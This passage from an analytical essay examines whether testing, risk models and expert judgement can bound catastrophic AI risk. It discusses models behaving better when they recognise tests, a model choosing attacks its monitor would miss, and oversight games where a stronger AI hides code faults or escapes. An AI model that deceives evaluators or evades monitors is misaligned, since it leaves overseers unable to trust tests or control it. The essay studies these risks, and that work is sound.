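Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, an engineer who sees no failures in 1,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3 in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, one failure during the test raises the 3 to 4.7, and two failures raise it to 6.3.

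The same rule works for hours, miles or years. To show that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need three billion hours (about 340,000 years) of operation without one.

| Limit | Failure-free experience needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 uses | 3,000 uses |
| 1 in 10,000 reactor-years (American benchmark for core damage) | 30,000 reactor-years |
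| 1 in 1 billion flight hours (one catastrophic failure condition) | 3 billion hours |
| 1 in 100 million a year (Russell's looser limit for extinction) | 300 million years |

A system that only just met the limit would probably fail this test. With a true failure rate of exactly 1 in a billion hours, it would have only a 5% chance of running for three billion hours without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

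Testers can divide the hours among many copies running at once. Three billion hours of testing take 34 years with 10,000 copies and about four months with a million. Few manufacturers could afford to test a million aircraft computers, but an AI company can copy a model cheaply and may already run it on that scale. A developer that examined a billion conversations and found no failures of a given kind could put an upper bound of 3 in a billion on the chance of such a failure in each conversation, provided it could recognise one.

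Testing still can't show that AI meets Russell's limit, because the limit applies to everything AI does in a year. Suppose people hold a billion conversations a day with AI systems, and any one of them could start the catastrophe. To keep the yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 100 million, the chance per conversation would have to be below about 1 in 37 quintillion. Testing for that would take as many conversations as the world would hold in 300 million years.

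### The 1993 results on software

In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control computer that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. A computer that just met this limit would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. Testing a single unit would take about 1.1 million years to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 units at once would take 114 years.

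However, programmers normally fix each mistake they find during testing, so the program improves. A reliability growth model estimates the program's current failure rate from its past failures. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure on each input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. They extended the trend and found that the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But by then failures would be so rare that finding the 23rd mistake would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last mistake that had to be fixed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

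Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing gives diminishing returns. Mistakes that cause frequent failures show up early, so programmers fix those first, and each later fix reduces the risk by less. In one military command system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold. In some large computer systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Testers would almost never find any particular one of these faults, but a program with thousands of them could fail every year.

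Butler and Finelli found an exception for programs that rarely receive input. A flight-control program handles at least ten inputs a second, while a program that handles one a day has far fewer chances to fail. If testers could run ten of the slower program's inputs every second, they would need only about 16 months to reach the same target. Some uses of AI resemble this case, such as a model that makes one important decision a day and takes a second to make it. Testing is harder to speed up for an agent that works on a task for days. Someone also has to judge whether each answer is right, which Butler and Finelli warned often takes longer than producing it.

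Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They accepted that much faster computers now let engineers simulate far longer tests, but thought this made other doubts more important, such as whether the simulator was faithful and whether the program that checked the results was correct. They also rejected the fixed limits that other writers had attributed to them, such as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. What testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. Meanwhile, the requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit 100 times stricter than the one for Sizewell B two decades earlier.

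### What a prior belief can add

The rule of three uses only the test results, but engineers usually know other things about a system. Bayesian statistics lets an analyst include that knowledge. The analyst starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about the failure rate held before the test, and updates it with the results.

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini began with an analyst who knows nothing about the program in advance. If it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, this analyst's probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

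*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

If an analyst starts with no knowledge of a program's reliability, 1,000 hours without a failure give the program an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without a failure. Bayesian statistics therefore doesn't remove the need for long tests for such an analyst.

An analyst with a strong prior can reach a strong conclusion after a short test, but the conclusion comes mostly from the prior. In the simplest version of the model, each hour of testing without failure adds one hour to the time the program has an even chance of surviving. If a regulator requires that time to be a million hours and the developer tests for only 1,000, the developer can meet the requirement only by having put the figure at 999,000 hours before the test began. The test then supplies 0.1% of the required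 total.

The prior might come from the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini considered a company whose method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous projects. If nothing else is known, the probability that the next project will also succeed is

(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next product fails. An AI company that had released ten models without a disaster might have other reasons for confidence in the eleventh, but its record alone would support a risk estimate of 1 in a million only after about a million such releases. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, but AI companies try to make each model more capable than the last, and people fear those new capabilities.

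In other branches of engineering, good theory can justify strong confidence in a design before it is tested. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will almost certainly hold 20, so engineers can test it with more weight than it will ever carry. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such measure of stress. A program may handle a difficult input correctly and fail on one that looks easier. They also calculated that a good record and a long successful test together give more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

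### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best example of an AI system whose developers have collected a long record. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

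That calculation assumes that nobody dies during the test. If some people do, the cars must drive much further. Kalra and Paddock found that measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. An 80% chance of detecting that driverless cars were 20% safer than people would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same fleet. If the cars were only 5% safer, the distance would be 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars matched the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling the cars to the public.

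A decade later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has nearly reached the shortest of these distances for deaths. It reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

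The company's own researchers produced these figures, but an independent study also found a large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, examined about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The Drive saw the limits of the available data as the study's main lesson. Human drivers do not report every crash to the police, for example, so researchers must decide how to correct for the missing ones.

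Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, so its safety data page, which covers 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, doesn't report them separately. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the comparison with human drivers counts crashes regardless of fault, so with this death included, 275 million miles would no longer be enough.

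A perfect record can mean little when it covers few miles, as Waymo's results for single cities show. Up to December 2025, its cars had no crashes with serious injury or death in either Austin or Los Angeles. At the human rate, the 10.7 million miles in Austin would have produced about two such crashes, with about a 15% chance of none. The 37.9 million miles in Los Angeles would have produced nearly six, with about a 0.3% chance of none. Waymo's data page gives a 100% reduction for both cities, but only the Los Angeles result is strong evidence that the cars have fewer such crashes than human drivers.

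Driverless cars show that large-scale testing can establish a lot about moderately rare harms. But they had advantages that a powerful new AI model would not. Crashes are easy to recognise, police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, and each crash harms few people. Waymo collected most of this evidence by carrying the public. Before releasing its cars, it used a safety case to decide that they were safe enough. It now checks that decision against the crash record, but a developer can't check a bound on extinction that way.

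### Estimating what the tests did not find

Some researchers are trying to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in a test of practical size. One approach is to look at how close the model came to failing.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a harmless answer 999,999 times and a dangerous one once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues, calls the chance of the dangerous answer the question's elicitation probability. Researchers can sometimes calculate it without waiting for the answer to appear, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in an answer gives the probability of that answer.

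Most questions have a tiny probability of triggering a failure, so the risk comes mainly from the few questions with the highest probabilities. As the number of questions grows, the highest probability among them tends to rise, and its negative logarithm falls by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows by a constant factor. Researchers can fit this pattern to the results of a small test and extrapolate to the number of questions people will ask after release.

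In an invented example, the worst of 100 questions has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the worst of 10,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. The negative logarithm of the probability has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the pattern continues, it will fall by another third, to 6.1, when the number of questions reaches a million, and the worst question will produce the dangerous answer about 1 time in 460. A company that had tested only 10,000 questions could use the pattern to estimate this risk in advance.

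Erik Jones and colleagues made forecasts of this kind for behaviours that included helping users make dangerous chemicals. They could predict across up to three orders of magnitude, such as from a test of 1,000 questions to a million. Such a forecast would be very useful to a company about to release a chatbot, but Russell's limit would require a much longer extrapolation. The method also depends on the new questions resembling the test questions. If one user in a billion asks something quite different, the worst questions in the test may not help predict the answer.

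Another approach uses the model's internal workings. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton estimated how often random text from a given source, such as computer code or Spanish, would make a small language model choose a particular next word. They selected words that came up between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They measured these rates by running about four billion inputs through each model, but limited their estimation methods to about 65,000.

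Wu and Hilton tried two kinds of method:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare word more likely, tests those more often, and corrects for having done so. Suppose a model fails whenever a prompt contains a word that appears in 1 in 10 million prompts. A tester can put that word into half of the test prompts and then count each resulting failure as one five-millionth of a failure, which gives the right total.
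- Activation extrapolation runs ordinary inputs and records the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a word. It then splits each set of numbers into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. With 65,000 inputs this gives about four billion combinations, some of which would produce the rare word even though none of the real inputs did.

Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation. On two of the small models, the best importance-sampling method was typically wrong by a factor of four to six, compared with about 13 for always guessing the same probability. The best extrapolation method fell in between. Errors of this size would be tolerable for many purposes, since reactor analysts also work with large uncertainties. But the task was far simpler than predicting a catastrophe, because the models were tiny, the "failure" was a single word, and the researchers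 knew exactly how likely each input was.

A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), found weaknesses in both methods. It reports that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so its estimate falls to zero, which is the most dangerous kind of error for a safety test. The method also needs the exact probability of every input, which nobody knows for the questions real people will ask. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events because it treats parts of the model's internal state as independent when they are not.

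The 2026 paper proposes reaching a rare event in stages. A tester scores each output by how close it comes to the failure, selects the inputs that produced the highest scores, generates more inputs like them, and repeats. If one input in ten passes each stage, nine stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in a billion. With 1,000 inputs per stage, this takes 9,000 inputs instead of billions. But small errors multiply across the stages, so overestimating the share that passes each stage by 20% makes the final figure about five times too high. The stages may also lead towards one kind of failure and miss another that begins differently.

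All these methods produce estimates, not bounds. Researchers check the estimates by running billions of inputs and counting how often the event occurs, so nobody can check an estimate for an event too rare to appear in that many inputs. The methods may still become important to the argument about premise 3, because they don't depend on seeing the failure happen.

### When the test differs from real use

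The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the system will face. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to use a failure rate measured in one setting to calculate the rate in another. This is a serious problem for an open-ended system because nobody can list all the settings in which it will be used. Some users also search for failures deliberately. If a model gives dangerous instructions in response to 1 in 10 million ordinary prompts, a criminal who knows how to phrase the request may need only a few attempts.

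Trials must also be independent. Developers often build large tests by writing some basic questions and having a computer vary them. Suppose a million questions are variations on 1,000 originals. If all the variations on one original tend to succeed or fail together, the test may contain little more information than 1,000 separate trials. The bound on the failure rate is then nearer to 3 in 1,000 than to 3 in a million. Butler and Finelli raised a related objection to running several different programs and letting them vote. Experiments showed that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and Littlewood and Strigini explained that some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

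A further assumption is that the system doesn't change. Waymo combines the miles driven by all versions of its software, because each version alone has driven too few to give clear results. This is a reasonable way to measure the service's overall effect, but it can't show that the newest version is as safe as the average. Littlewood and Strigini warned that correcting one fault can introduce a worse one, so strictly the count of failure-free hours should start again after each change. AI developers often retrain their models and connect them to new tools, sometimes within weeks of a release.

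### Models that recognise tests

An AI model might behave differently if it recognises a test, and this can make any number of successful trials worthless as evidence of how it will behave in use. Mileage tests of driverless cars do not have this problem, because recording a car's mileage should not change how it drives.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *f* of real situations and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. Let *s* be the share of tests that it mistakes for real situations. It then misbehaves in a fraction *s* × *f* of the tests. After *n* tests without a failure, the rule of three limits this product to 3/*n*, so the bound on misbehaviour in real use is

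*f* ≤ 3 ÷ (*n* × *s*).

If the model recognises 90% of tests, *s* is 0.1 and the bound is ten times weaker than it looks. If it recognises all of them, *s* is zero and there is no bound. The developer cannot correct for this without knowing *s*, and a larger test of the same kind doesn't help find it.

Researchers have begun to measure how well models recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both models and people recognised tests more easily when the AI acted as an agent.

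A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently because of it. Anthropic looked for such a change in behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The company reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit. It may have suspected a test in others without saying so. When researchers weakened the internal signals connected with this recognition, the model misbehaved more in some of the tests. Part of its good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the test, although it still behaved well in most cases.

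The problem of models recognising tests had grown by early 2026. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found no flagrant misbehaviour. But the model's output referred to being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without a lot of further work.

Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise, for example by building them from records of real conversations. This works best for ordinary uses. A test of whether a model would seize control of a power station has to use a simulated one, and a capable model may notice that it isn't real. The failures that matter most to Russell and Tegmark are therefore among the hardest to test realistically.

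### What testing can support

Testing is much more useful for common failures in narrow uses. Suppose a bank wants to know how often an AI system gives customers the wrong interest rate. It can take a random sample of 30,000 real questions and check the system's answers against its own records. If every answer is right, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the system makes this mistake less than once in 10,000 questions. The bound holds as long as customers keep asking similar questions and nobody changes the system. People sometimes call such a result a statistical certificate, because it gives a failure rate and a confidence level for a stated set of inputs.

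Tests can show that a system is too dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is safe enough. If the limit were one failure per million trials, a model that just met it would have about a 0.1% chance of failing even once in 1,000 trials, so a single failure would be strong evidence that the model did not meet the limit. A regulator could use tests to reject models even if no test could justify approving one.

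Engineers have long worked within the modest reliability that tests can establish. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. By the rule of three, 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure. Designers who needed a lower risk had to add protection that did not rely on the software.

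An AI developer could try the same approach with a model and a separate monitor that stops dangerous actions. If the model attempts such an action once in 10,000 tasks, and the monitor misses one attempt in 10,000, the two figures multiply to 1 in 100 million per task. Testing could confirm each figure separately. But the multiplication is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to miss the attempts the model actually makes than the ones used to test it, and a model trying to evade the monitor would choose the attempts the monitor was most likely to miss. Butler and Finelli had the same difficulty with combinations of programs. To confirm by experiment that two programs fail independently at such low rates, a tester would have to observe how often they fail together, which would take as long as testing the whole system.

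## Estimates from risk models and expert judgement

Several groups have tried to calculate the risk from AI the way nuclear engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown, and others have asked experts how likely a catastrophe is. Both approaches give numbers for harms that nobody has seen. Premise 3 depends on whether any of those numbers is a bound on the risk.

### A model of one kind of cyberattack

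SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, has published some of the most detailed models. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. In each model, the expected loss per year is a product of four factors:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

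One model covers gangs of about ten skilled criminals who steal a small company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. The researchers first estimated losses if AI gave the gangs no real help. They divided an attack into steps that must all succeed, and gave each step a most likely probability of success and a range. The table leaves out two preparatory steps that they assumed always succeed.

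| Step | Most likely chance of success | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keeping remote control | 90% | 80–100% |
| Sending the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
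| Encrypting files | 80% | 60–90% |

The nine most likely values multiply to 6.4%. The researchers assumed ten gangs, 200 attempts per gang each year and about $0.8 million of damage per success, so the yearly loss is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million.

Some of these inputs rest on little evidence. The researchers estimated the number of gangs by multiplying an assumed 700 criminal groups by a series of rough shares, such as the share that attacks companies of this size. They arrived at ten, with a range from one to 40. Three lines of reasoning gave 150, 350 and 400 attempts a year, and the researchers settled on 200.

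They also checked the result against real-world data. If all such criminals earned as much per person as these gangs do in the model, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. A published count for 2024 was $813 million. This is reassuring about the total, but it is only a weak check on the separate steps, because an error in one can cancel an error in another.

### Adding AI to the model

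Murray and colleagues then estimated how each factor would change if the gangs had unrestricted use of an AI model. Few direct measurements of this exist, so they showed nine security experts tasks from two public tests of hacking skill and asked how an AI that could solve those tasks would change each factor. The experts discussed their answers and then revised them. This risk model alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other eight risk models the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts.

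A computer then drew a random value for each factor from one expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times. The results show how uncertain the total is, given the uncertainty in the inputs. The figures below come from the simulated experts.

| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely yearly loss | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
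| A model that solves every task in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

For the AI models of late 2025, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. The estimates also depend on the choice of experts. Human experts expected AI to increase the losses much more than simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. In two of the nine risk models, the AI of 2025 seemed to reduce the losses. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so excluded the worst outcomes.

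Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also assume that defenders don't respond to the new threat, and their models don't cover entirely new kinds of attack.

### Problems that more data may not solve

Cybercrime is one of the easier risks to model because thousands of attacks happen every year. In their report on a workshop of 22 specialists, Jackson and colleagues describe modelling problems that would be worse for rarer harms.

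Most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, which is seldom justified. Suppose an attack has five steps, and AI makes each step either easy (a 90% chance of success) or hard (10%), with equal probability. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. But an AI model that is good at one step is usually good at the others. If the five steps are either all easy or all hard, the attack succeeds about 30% of the time. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded and given the AI's test score. Modelling the dependence between every pair of inputs would take far more estimates, since ten inputs have 45 pairs.

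A model also covers only the scenarios its builders chose to include. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods therefore give something like a lower bound on the total risk, but a developer needs an upper bound to show that risk is below a limit.

Finally, researchers can't check a model of AI catastrophe against past catastrophes, the way an insurer can check a flood model against past floods. They can check whether the model is consistent and how much its result changes when an input changes, but a consistent model can still be wrong.

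### Adapting the reactor method

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to fix the problem of arbitrary scenarios. Engineers can divide an electricity grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but they can't divide a neural network this way, and its developers may retrain it at any time. The paper compares assessing AI risk to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

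The assessors work through the system's "aspects" instead of listing its parts. These aspects are its abilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of society it could affect. The assessors trace possible harms forward from each aspect, then work backwards from each harm to whatever would make it possible. They might find, for example, that knowledge of industrial control systems is a minor concern by itself but a serious one in a system that can also act on the internet without supervision.

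The assessors then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, for example a factor of ten wide, and record their assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. The bands reflect the uncertainty better than exact percentages would, but they limit what anyone can conclude. If the estimates for three successive steps are each uncertain by a factor of ten, their product is uncertain by a factor of up to 1,000.

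A systematic search makes assessors less likely to overlook dangers, but it can't show that they have found them all. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend a generous margin for unforeseen dangers. They also write that the most dependable numerical assurances about advanced AI will be those that can be proved.

### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case often ends in an unqualified claim, such as that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) ask how sure a reader should be of such a claim. They compare it to a forecast of sunshine from someone whose forecasts are right 95% of the time. That figure measures the forecaster's reliability, and it would apply equally to a forecast that itself contained a probability.

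They examined a fragment of a safety case which argues that an AI model lacks the skill to help cyberattackers. The fragment has seven parts, and the conclusion holds only if all seven do. If the parts are independent and each deserves confidence *c*, then 95% confidence in the conclusion requires

*c*^7 = 0.95, so *c* ≈ 99.3%.

A more cautious method is to add up the doubts instead of multiplying the confidences. Dividing the permitted 5% of doubt equally among the seven parts again gives a required confidence of about 99.3% in each. For an argument with 100 parts, the same method would require 99.95%.

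Barrett and colleagues think such high figures would be very hard to justify, especially for parts that depend on predictions. They suggest that separate arguments for the same conclusion might help. Two independent arguments that each deserve 90% confidence would together leave 1% doubt, though two arguments about the same AI model may contain the same mistake. They leave open whether a safety case can reach the confidence needed for catastrophic harms. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) states that the same difficulty partly applies to its method.

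### Measuring how well weak AI can supervise strong AI

The models described so far mostly concern misuse by people. To estimate the risk of losing control of AI itself, Engels and colleagues studied scalable oversight, a plan for keeping control in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. They set up games between language models in which a supervisor, the "Guard", faces a model trying to defeat it, the "Houdini".

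They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins about one game in 11. The researchers gave each model separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with general ability. They expected a model's skill to stay flat until it was capable enough to play, then rise, and level off once it played perfectly. Skill at a simple counting game with a known winning strategy followed this pattern.

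The four main games were more complex. The last column shows the researchers' estimate of how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group of five villagers identify one hidden killer | 13.5% |
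| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company in a role-play | 9.4% |

The Debate result is hardly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap in ability grew.

These estimates already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, but more stages can still help if the game favours the Guard. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both sides, and the game favours Guards so much that the first Guard has a 50% chance against a target 400 points above it in general ability. Splitting that gap into two 200-point stages gives each Guard a 200-point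 advantage in skill and a 76% chance of winning, so both stages succeed 58% of the time. In a game that favours neither side, one stage succeeds 9% of the time and two stages succeed 6% of the time.

Some results are encouraging. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, greater general ability helped Guards more than Houdinis. In Backdoor Code it helped Houdinis more, but mainly because stronger Houdinis wrote more working programs. They were no better at hiding the fault in programs that worked.

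### From the games to a 90% chance of losing control

The Guardian reported Tegmark's figure of 90% alongside this study but did not explain how he calculated it. The study's main text does not include his figure. The closest results are the failure rates at a 400-point gap, which are 90% for Backdoor Code and about 91% for Wargames.

Several assumptions are needed to turn either result into a 90% chance of losing control of a superintelligence:

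- The AI tries to escape. In the games it did so because the researchers told it to.
- Real oversight is about as hard as the game. In Wargames, another language model decided what happened, and Engels and colleagues warn that role-playing an escape differs greatly from carrying one out.
- The gap is 400 points. A superintelligence could be much further ahead, or developers could move in smaller steps.
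- The fitted lines continue beyond the models in the study, and the stages of oversight succeed or fail independently.
- Developers have no other effective protection.

The choice of game alone can change the estimate greatly. Debate, for example, would give a failure rate of 48%. The true chance of losing control could be higher or lower than any of these figures.

The 90% is best understood as the chance that a certain kind of supervision fails against a much stronger AI that is trying to defeat it. It does not include the chance that anyone builds such an AI or that the AI turns against people, and it is not a probability of extinction. The paper claims less than the figure suggests. It calls the work a first small step and says that the method would estimate the Compton constant if researchers applied it to more realistic games.

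### What experts believe

Most of the probabilities in public debate come from personal judgement, not published models. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes other than extinction. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, gives no number but expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment.

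Surveys draw on more than a few famous names, but their results depend on how the questions are worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance of the same outcome through people's inability to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Even if the researchers thought seriously about the question, their answers are not measurements of the risk.

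Forecasters with good records give lower figures. In 2022 the US-based Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for subject specialists and "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. The two groups had months to exchange arguments and were offered rewards for persuading each other, but their views hardly converged.

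Spread evenly over the 78 years, even the sceptical superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or roughly 5,000 times Russell's looser limit. To meet that limit, a developer would have to justify much greater confidence in AI's safety than the superforecasters had.

### Are these probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such figures. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases and no established theory, so estimates of its probability rest only on personal judgement.

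Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody can measure how well a forecaster judges very rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 disasters whose true chance is 1 in 10,000. She overstates the risk a hundredfold, but if none of the disasters happens, her record won't reveal the error, because there would be a 37% chance of no disasters even if 1% were right every time. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not impose costly restrictions on the basis of such estimates. They prefer policies that would be useful even if the risk of extinction is negligible.

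Defenders of the numbers reply that the alternative is usually vaguer and no better founded. The blogger Scott Alexander made this case a few months earlier in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). "Unlikely" might mean 1% to one person and 30% to another, and a number at least removes that confusion. A government that leaves AI companies alone is also acting as though the risk is low enough to accept, even if it never states that judgement. Murray and colleagues add that detailed figures let experts find exactly where they disagree, which is an advantage of a stepwise model over a single percentage.

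Narayanan and Kapoor also differ from Russell on who bears the burden of proof, which better forecasting would not settle. They start from the principle that a state needs good reasons to restrict people, so unreliable estimates count against regulation, whereas under Russell's rule they count against the company.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that "10%" should not be used in a cost-benefit calculation as if it were a measured risk. But their argument applies equally to low estimates such as 1 in a million, which are no better supported by a record of past extinctions.

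### How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, and many have been too low. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the specialists had given 8.6%.

The tournament's forecasts of AI performance were also too low for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. The superforecasters underestimated progress on both tests by more than the specialists did.

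This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate, to the extent that they thought extinction unlikely because they expected AI to develop slowly. It is weaker evidence for the high estimates, because someone who correctly predicts how quickly AI improves can still be wrong about whether it will escape control.

### What estimates can still do

None of these methods gives a bound on the risk of catastrophe. The 95th percentile in SaferAI's model shows only how high the experts' own ranges reach, so the true figure can be well above it if the experts have all overlooked something. Proofs and tests also raise the question of how far to trust a model, which a later section discusses.

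An estimate that is too low can still justify rejecting a system. Suppose a careful model of a single scenario puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year, and the limit is 1 in 100 million. Adding other scenarios would only raise the total, so the developer would have to show that this estimate was about 10,000 times too high.

Estimates are also useful for choosing between safeguards. In the ransomware model, halving the chance of any one step halves the total loss, whether that loss is $9 million or $1.7 billion. A company can therefore choose between two equally expensive safeguards, one that halves the chance of one step and one that cuts the chance of another by a tenth, without knowing the total. To decide whether either is worth buying, it needs at least a rough estimate of the total. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models on different assumptions. If the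 models give different damage estimates but the same safeguard works best in all of them, that may be enough to act on.

Setting and enforcing a limit on catastrophic risk requires stronger evidence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), another paper from SaferAI, recommends calculating probabilities for most AI risks but seeking deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events.

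## Bounds from mathematical proof

A proof about a computer program can cover every possible input, including those nobody would think to test. Some advocates of numerical limits therefore hope proofs will supply the bounds that tests and risk models cannot. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general plan. Its co-authors include Russell, Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

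### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

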